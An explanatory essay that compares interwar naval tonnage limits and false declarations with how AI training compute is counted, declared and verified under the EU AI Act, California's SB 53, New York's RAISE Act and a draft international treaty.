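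A complaint could also endanger the 1935 agreement, which was still useful. British and German experts thought Germany could not reach its 35 per cent limit before 1942. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, also valued the agreement's separate limits for each type of ship because they pushed Germany toward a fleet with the same mix of ships as Britain's. He thought such a fleet would be easier to beat than one of submarines and commerce raiders.

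In 1938 Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's senior ministers, threatened to build up to full British strength. The Admiralty and the Foreign Office called this a bluff, but also wrote that a general understanding with Germany would hardly be possible if it renounced the naval agreement. A quarrel over the size of two battleships might have given Germany a reason to renounce it.

Timing also discouraged a complaint against Italy. When the Gorizia reached Gibraltar, the Washington treaty was due to expire in four months, and the ship had already served for more than four years. Britain was trying to repair its relations with Italy after the Italian conquest of Ethiopia, and the Spanish Civil War had just begun. Even a successful complaint could not have made the cruiser lighter, though it might have made Italy more careful about its new battleships.

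Warnings could also get lost between departments. In December 1936 Troubridge wrote from Berlin that Germany would abandon the naval agreement "when the time is ripe". The sentence reached the director of naval intelligence but not the Foreign Office. Weapons and Warfare suggests the ambassador may have left it out because he thought an attaché should keep to naval matters.

Raeder's lawyer later argued at Nuremberg that every expert would notice the increased tonnage of the Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and, as far as he knew, had noticed it, according to a transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website. He was arguing a case, so this is poor evidence of what the Admiralty believed.

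### Wark and Maiolo on the Bismarck

Historians disagree about why the Admiralty accepted 35,000 tons for the Bismarck. Wesley Wark, in *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys* (1983), stresses a failure of intelligence. On this view, the Admiralty misread its evidence because it had already decided that Germany was building its fleet for the Baltic.

Joseph Maiolo puts more weight on policy. He examined the Admiralty's technical intelligence in *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996). In *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-1939* (1998), he argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Germany was more rational and complex than earlier historians had thought. On this view, the Admiralty wanted limits on ship size to last while Britain rebuilt its fleet, and had little to gain from proving that Germany had broken them.

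Some officers suspected the truth in early 1937, but their doubts had no effect on policy, which supports Maiolo. An unsigned account in Weapons and Warfare calls such views "politically inconvenient" but cites no document for that remark. The Director of Naval Construction's mistake about the Baltic supports Wark.

Events after Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939 also support Wark's view. The Admiralty no longer had a treaty with Germany to protect, and once the war began it had strong reason to give its captains the best available estimate of the Bismarck's size. If it still believed that the ship was about as heavy as a British battleship, it had not been concealing a better figure for diplomatic reasons. Diplomatic policy may nonetheless explain why nobody tried harder to check the German declaration before the war. An Admiralty estimate from 1937 or 1938 that put the ship well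 above 35,000 tons would considerably strengthen Maiolo's case.

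## How training compute is defined, counted and declared

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Like tonnage, it is a physical quantity used as a proxy for power, and the builder usually calculates it.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Almost all of this work is addition and multiplication. One such calculation, on numbers that can have a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

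FLOP measures the work done, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, much as nautical miles measure distance and knots measure speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An AI chip performing 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10²⁵.

### Why rules count operations

With more compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters, on more text, or both, and each usually makes the model more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) argue for using compute partly because it combines both quantities in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily, but they also call it an "imperfect proxy".

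Developers can also estimate compute before they build the model. This matters for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty against building AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Naval constructors, by contrast, knew a ship's guns, armour and intended speed from the drawings.

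Developers also get a more capable model from the same amount of training compute as they improve their algorithms and data. French designers similarly fitted six times as much armour into a 10,000-ton cruiser in 1931 as they had in 1924.

### One training run counted two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For each token, the computers use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all:

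training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for the model. Using all 671 billion would give a result eighteen times too high.

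The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. If the developer uses 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 65 days (5,616,000 seconds), the result is the same:

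16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,616,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer can easily record the number of chips and days, but utilisation is less certain. At 35 per cent utilisation the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵, and at 45 per cent it would be 4.0 × 10²⁵. For two of its examples, the European Commission took the hours of chip use from the developers' published descriptions and assumed 50 per cent utilisation.

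A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, and chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The draft treaty uses either the plain total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, training in 32 bits would double the treaty's figure but not the Commission's. Under either rule, a developer cannot reduce its total by switching from 16-bit numbers to less precise ones.

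### Four sets of thresholds

The same run falls on different sides of the lines that lawmakers have drawn or proposed:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it | The 3.6 × 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 3.6 times the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | 36% of the threshold |
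| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | 36% of the threshold |
| Draft treaty | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run | 3,600 times the threshold |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Run prohibited | 36 times the threshold |

Only the draft treaty sets a limit like those in the naval treaties. Under the three laws, a developer may exceed the threshold by any amount if it accepts the duties, so it has less to gain from a false figure than a navy that wanted a 14,000-ton cruiser. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for a limit below the largest existing examples, because it required navies to scrap ships.

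The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

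In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission has the power to do so but had not committed to it.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes. They knew that a compute threshold could miss dangerous models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might pose significant catastrophic risk in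 future and require another law.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states impose further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally identified these developers by compute cost instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

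The draft treaty is still a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### What developers have to count

All four definitions count the main training run, called pre-training. They also count fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on more specialised material, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to do more of what worked. They differ in how they treat the other computing that surrounds these stages.

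| | EU guidelines | California | New York | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Each counted as a separate run |
| Error allowed | 30% | None stated | None stated | None stated |

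Synthetic data are examples that an AI model generates for use in training. Under the European guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. These operations may be hard to track, because the developer may not know at the time which samples it will use or which model it will use them in. A developer that starts from an existing model or combines several must also include the compute that went into those models.

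The European Commission describes its lists as examples because techniques change too fast for a complete list. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but this leaves some cases unclear. In reinforcement learning, for example, a separate "reward model" often scores the model's attempts. The guidelines exclude the compute for training the reward model but do not mention the compute for running it. The general rule suggests that the compute for running it should count.

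The EU also uses the term "training compute" for two different measures. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify which models are general-purpose. For this threshold, developers count only the operations that directly update the parameters, so they leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they use the wider, cumulative total. The London treaty of 1930 similarly had one definition of standard displacement for surface ships and another for submarines.

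California's definition is much shorter. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". New York's definition covers the original run and subsequent training. Both count operations on whole numbers, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by using whole numbers instead of fractions.

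Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to generate synthetic data and 6 × 10²⁵ to train on them. If it counts both, the total is 10 per cent over the American threshold. If it counts only the training, the total is 40 per cent under. Each reading is defensible, because the laws refer to computing power used to train the model but do not specify whether preparing the data is part of training. The naval definition had a similar weakness, but it made a difference of about 3 per cent of a cruiser's tonnage.

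The draft treaty applies its thresholds to each run, not to the finished model, so a failed run needs the same approval as a successful one. But the text has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then do two more runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. All three would be within their limits, because the treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP for training after the first stage, but the model's total would be 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could still stop this, since they must approve every run above 10²² FLOP.

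### Who calculates the figure and who receives it

The EU comes closest to the naval system of declarations and, like the 1936 naval treaty, requires advance notice. A model's provider, the company responsible for it, must estimate the total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. In the example, the provider would report 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of its compute and give notice if the total later passes the threshold or becomes likely to.

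Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A provider could therefore honestly declare 3.6 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was anywhere from about 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵. This allowance is very generous by naval standards, since it would have covered the false declarations for the Mogami and the Bismarck, though not for the Admiral Hipper.

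The allowance for error is easier to justify for compute, because a provider makes its first estimate before training and many rules set their thresholds a factor of ten apart. It matters most when an estimate is near a threshold. A provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10²⁴ has nothing to report, although the true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still fall within the permitted error.

A provider over the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties, but it has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. A navy could not argue that a cruiser of 10,500 tons should be exempt from the treaty limit because its guns were weak. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what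 the Act means.

Responsibility is less clear when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, it could use almost 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties, even though that exceeds the threshold for a new model. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies keep for their own use.

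In California and New York, developers decide for themselves whether they have passed 10²⁶ operations, and neither law appears to require them to tell the state their compute figure. The duties can begin before training ends, since the New York State Senate text covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. New York also requires a public report on each model before or at its release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so it could ask for the compute figure later.

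Under the draft treaty, each government would report training runs above 10²² FLOP to a new international body before they began. The government would provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Such a system would have to check declared runs and look for undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to organise its survey of possible methods.

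### Which omissions resemble fuel

The Washington negotiators probably left out fuel because navies needed different amounts of it. A similar argument supports leaving some kinds of computing out of training compute, because developers need different amounts of them and they add little or nothing to the finished model.

The closest match is the "recomputation of activations", an obscure item in the European list. When the computers work out how to adjust the parameters, they need the intermediate results from the first part of the calculation. They can store these results or, if memory is short, calculate them again. Recalculating all of them raises the count from about six operations per parameter and token to about eight, which would take the example from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ without changing the resulting model. Counting the extra work would penalise a developer for having chips with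 less memory, so the guidelines leave it out. A developer that uses the hardware method has to subtract it, because the chips are also busy during recomputation.

Safety testing is also a good match. The guidelines exclude evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A more dangerous model needs more testing, and counting it would give developers a reason to do less. Under the draft treaty, a technical body could similarly exempt runs for safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The match is looser because that body would decide which activities were safe, whereas fuel was exempt on every ship.

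The case for leaving out failed experiments is weaker. One reason to leave them out is that a new company may need more trial and error than an experienced one. But the guidelines exclude experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and those lessons can be valuable. A rich developer could run thousands of small experiments to find an efficient method, then declare only the final run. The naval treaties likewise did not count what a navy spent on testing hull designs before it laid the keel.

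Public synthetic data are exempt because developers often cannot tell them apart from other text on the internet, and so cannot count the compute used to generate them.

None of the four definitions includes the operations a model uses to answer questions after release. That number depends largely on how many customers the model has, and a model should not cross a threshold just because it is popular. But many models give better answers when they use more operations per question, so the definitions miss some of what these models can do, much as standard displacement missed a ship's range by leaving out fuel.

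The omission least like fuel concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines count the operations used to generate those outputs, if they are not public, but not the ones used to train the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens for a new model with 30 billion parameters:

| Stage | FLOP | Counted for the new model |
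|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the smaller model on them | 9.0 × 10²³ | Yes |

The declared total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, about half the European threshold, although the new model depends on eight times as much compute. If the developer had generated three times as much text and kept the best third, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the rules would have covered the model. The difference between these totals has little to do with how much compute the model needed. A better defence of excluding the larger model's training compute is that a company distilling someone else's model may not know how much was used, and that the larger model may already be subject to the rules.

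New York originally tried to close this gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the first version of the act also covered a smaller model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from one of the most advanced models. The amended act follows California's definition, so a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

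## Checking a declared compute figure, and how far the comparison with tonnage holds

Limits on tonnage had five weaknesses that could also affect limits on compute. Navies counted differently in good faith, moved weight into exempt items, got more fighting power from each ton, split their tonnage to suit the rules, and declared less than their ships weighed. Most of these problems are worse for compute, but lying may be easier to catch because a developer needs chips and electricity from suppliers who keep their own records.

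### Honest differences in counting

Under the American laws, two honest developers could declare compute figures for the same training run that differ by almost a factor of two, depending on whether they count the computing used to generate synthetic data. The difference between two honest navies' tonnage figures for the same cruiser could be about 3 per cent.

Developers also use several kinds of chip, so they have to convert their computing to a common unit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing among uses, measured in hours on a reference chip such as Nvidia's H100. Each company would also publish its conversion ratios. An equivalent naval rule would have required each power to state how many shells and days of food it had counted toward standard displacement. In 1931 the Admiralty could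 not find this out about other navies.

The plan in Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) depends on separating work that makes models more capable from everything else a company does. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. Counting all of a company's work would achieve that, but it would discourage safety research and service to customers. They therefore exempt some work, and would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI progress.

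### Work outside the count

Designers could add oil to a cruiser without using up treaty tonnage, but the oil mainly increased its range. Compute that isn't counted in the training total, however, can make a model better at the tasks the rules are about.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much capability can change after pre-training. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, in April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the two models had roughly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 points a year once reasoning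 models appeared. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which all the laws count. None of them count the extra operations o3 uses for each answer. Epoch AI points out that developers increased both within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

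Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most laws on advanced AI assumed that more capable models would come from larger pre-training runs, just as developers were turning to inference-time reasoning. The criticism is only partly fair to the present thresholds, which count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses after release.

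Dean and Larsen's approach would close some of the gaps by limiting a company's research instead of each model. Their capabilities category includes experiments, data generation and training, so it would cover failed experiments. It would also cover the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled, if the same company trained both. In their illustration, an unrestricted company uses 66 per cent of its computing for this category, and a restricted one uses 20 per cent.

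### More capability from each operation

A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of how fast developers are learning to do more with the same compute. The table adds a fourth, calculated from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
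| Epoch AI | Training compute needed to reach a set performance | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open models, allowing for cheaper hardware | 3 times | 25 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | His own guess | 4 times | 20 months |
| Patel and Han | Small training runs with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 44 months |

The first three are close, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and Han trained models using every combination of each year's published methods and public data. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, so the gains may differ in full-size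 models.

At the middle rates, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. Warship design improved far more slowly. French constructors freed roughly 15 per cent of a cruiser's weight in the seven years between the Duquesne and the Algérie. A tonnage limit could therefore still restrain what navies built after a decade, while a compute threshold loses most of its effect in two or three years unless someone lowers it.

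The most recent data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

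This does not directly measure capability per operation, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used much more compute in quick succession. The acceleration would then be partly a one-time recovery. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is certain.

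The measurements are also open to question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. It also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the figures do not correct for this, the earlier improvement may look slower than it was. But the change came almost two years before the faster fall began, so it cannot explain that fall.

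OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to support limits based on loss. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would take account of better methods as well as larger runs, which a count of operations cannot do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing that company's loss curve, but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports from Anthropic's post that a limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

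Mowshowitz adds that developers use different tokens and training data, which makes their models' losses hard to compare. The admirals had the same difficulty in 1929, when they tried to replace plain tons with a formula for fighting value and could not agree on its terms.

Slowing only the training runs also lets better methods accumulate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that progress could then come in a burst when a large run is approved. The American navy did something similar with the Baltimore class, which combined methods learned under the treaty with 4,000 more tons.

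### Splitting a run

Splitting a training run into parts is a bigger threat to a compute limit than splitting tonnage between ships was to the limit on individual ships, unless the compute rule adds the parts together. A developer can stop training, save the model and continue later, perhaps in another data centre, and the final model benefits from all the training, whereas a navy that built two 5,000-ton cruisers could not join them into one of 10,000 tons.

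The European rules add the separate jobs together, but an inspector still has to find them. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, each entry in a company's log would identify a job's chips, time, code and data, and any other jobs it started. For a model answering questions, the log would also record whether the answers later went into training. An auditor could use these links to reassemble a divided run.

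The links cover only the company's own computing. Lifland points out that a company could use another company's model for its research, and Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the likely evasions. Plenty of outside computing is available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Auditors who visited only those five would therefore probably miss most of the world's AI compute.

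### Estimating a run from outside

A prohibition like the draft treaty's would give developers a much stronger motive than present laws do to understate their compute, and outsiders would want to check the declared figures.

Epoch AI often uses the hardware method, which needs the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the numerical precision and the utilisation. If a developer does not report one of these, Epoch AI infers it from public information or similar runs. For example, it may assume that Google used that year's generation of its own chips.

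Uncertainty about utilisation alone leaves a wide margin of error. In a study of spending by Chinese developers, Epoch AI assumed that utilisation was between 15 and 35 per cent for pre-training. The run of 16,000 chips for 65 days would come to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, but 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 15 per cent.

Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips and the length of a run to within 25 per cent each, and utilisation to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 1.7. With an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵, the true figure could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 6.1 × 10²⁵. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit could halve the estimate. The corresponding error in estimating a foreign cruiser's displacement was about 7 per cent.

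Such an estimate is still useful when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The whole range lies above the European threshold and below the American ones. But an outsider could not use it to show that a developer had declared 2.5 × 10²⁵ for a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵, an understatement of about 30 per cent.

Developers do not publish enough to narrow these margins. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If that trend continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but more likely the companies with larger runs have not released the details. The loss curves from OpenAI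 and Anthropic do not fill this gap, because converting loss into operations requires knowing how efficient the training was.

### Checks on chips, power and records

Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people.

A chip registry would help to reveal undeclared computing by recording who owns each AI chip and where it is. The registry could be checked against an independent total from the manufacturer's sales records. Outsiders can estimate some of these sales. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. The 16,000-chip run would need less than 1 per cent of that. A registry would have to be almost complete to rule out a hidden run of this size, and it would not record what the registered chips were doing.

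Data-centre inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity they use. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and an electricity supply of about 1.1 gigawatts. At that rate, 16,000 chips need about 25 megawatts. The operator of a secret site would have trouble hiding that demand from the local power company, but at New Carlisle it would be just over 2 per cent of the load. If the whole site could be used for one training run at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 36 hours. An inspector who came once a month could easily miss it, so the metering would have to be continuous.

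Workload records would show what the chips were supposed to be doing. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. Each report would describe about 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the computing in that category, 30 independent draws would miss all of it only 4 per cent of the time. If it had mislabelled a hundredth, they would miss it 74 per cent of the time. Over six months of reports, the chance of missing the smaller amount falls to about 2 per cent, provided that the auditor can recognise a misleading description.

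Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That might be good enough for a rule that limits research to a fifth of a company's computing, but it is too loose for a limit on a single run. Six per cent of a 700,000-chip fleet is 42,000 chips, which in 65 days could perform 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than nine times the European threshold.

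Inspectors would test whether a declared run took place as described by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and the order of the data. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results with the saved copies. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would take 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The results may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Inspectors would have to set a tolerance that allowed for these small differences but did not let a false record pass.

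A genuine record can also leave out earlier work. A developer could secretly train a large model, use it to write training text, and declare only the smaller model trained on that text. Inspectors who re-ran any interval of the declared training would get the recorded result, so they would also need to examine where the data came from. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool a re-run as one of the problems still to be solved.

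| Check | What it could catch | What remains undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing chips | Ways to find chips and sites outside the registry |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips working harder than the records show | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and predictions of the power each job should use |
| Taps on the links between chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | The taps, and a way to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job |
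| Security features inside chips | False logs | Designs that rival states would trust; some existing chips might need replacing |
| Workload records | Mislabelled or missing jobs | Auditing that works against a determined cheat |
| Partial re-running | A false account of a declared run | Tests for deceptive data and code, and computers trusted by both sides |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret runs or sites | Little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work |

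Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of these technologies had not been built or seriously tested. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), still describes the technical tools as not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and wrote the overview partly with AI. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Governments could start with whistleblowers and interviews, much as the navies of the 1930s relied on attachés and shipyard gossip.

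### A finished ship and a finished model

The British dockyard at Gibraltar could examine the cruiser Gorizia more than four years after it entered service and find that it was too heavy. Inspectors can't measure the compute used to train an AI model by examining the finished model. Someone with a copy can count its parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. A 400-billion-parameter model takes up the same disk space after training on 15 trillion tokens as after 30 trillion, although training on 30 trillion takes twice as much compute.

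Testing what the model can do does not establish the compute figure either, because a strong result could come from a large training run, better data, more reinforcement learning or more computing for each answer. An inspector therefore has to observe the training or rely on records made at the time. If a developer destroys those records, nobody can recover the figure from the model alone.

The equipment is easier to trace than the model. A navy could misreport a ship's weight without outside help because it controlled both the ship and the paperwork. A developer has to buy chips from a few manufacturers and electricity from a supplier, and it often rents the building. To hide a large run completely, it would also need to falsify or conceal those companies' records. This check is weaker if the developer's government helps with the deception or makes the chips itself.

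### What papers on AI agreements take from the Washington treaty

Scher and colleagues use the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the largest existing examples, but it is only a partial one. The treaty's limit for new capital ships was lower than the Hood's displacement, and many ships were scrapped under it, but Britain kept the Hood.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how such agreements end. He considers the treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on weapons that did not yet exist, and he describes its exit clause almost correctly. Any power could give two years' notice without a reason, and the treaty had a minimum term that he puts at about 14 years. He wrongly says that Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period", when it did so less than 13 years after the signing. He also describes displacement as a volume,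 but the treaty limited weight.

Finke's mistakes over the date and the unit do not affect his argument, but his use of the treaty's success is more doubtful. He would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop advanced AI, partly because the Washington treaty did relatively well. But that treaty had exits. Article XXIII let any one power end it for everyone, as Japan did, though none could leave while the others stayed bound. Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations.

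If an outside state might catch up, Finke recommends a five-year agreement with four months' notice of withdrawal. He bases the notice period on the fastest known construction of a leading AI data centre, which took about four months. The Washington powers chose two years' notice when a battleship could take four years to build.

The treaty also provided for technical change, which Finke's summary does not mention. Article XXI called for a conference eight years after the treaty came into force to consider changes made necessary by "possible technical and scientific developments". Eight years was a reasonable interval for warships. If capability per operation triples every year, a compute limit left unchanged for that long would end up allowing a model as capable as one that would have needed about 6,500 times the limit at the start.
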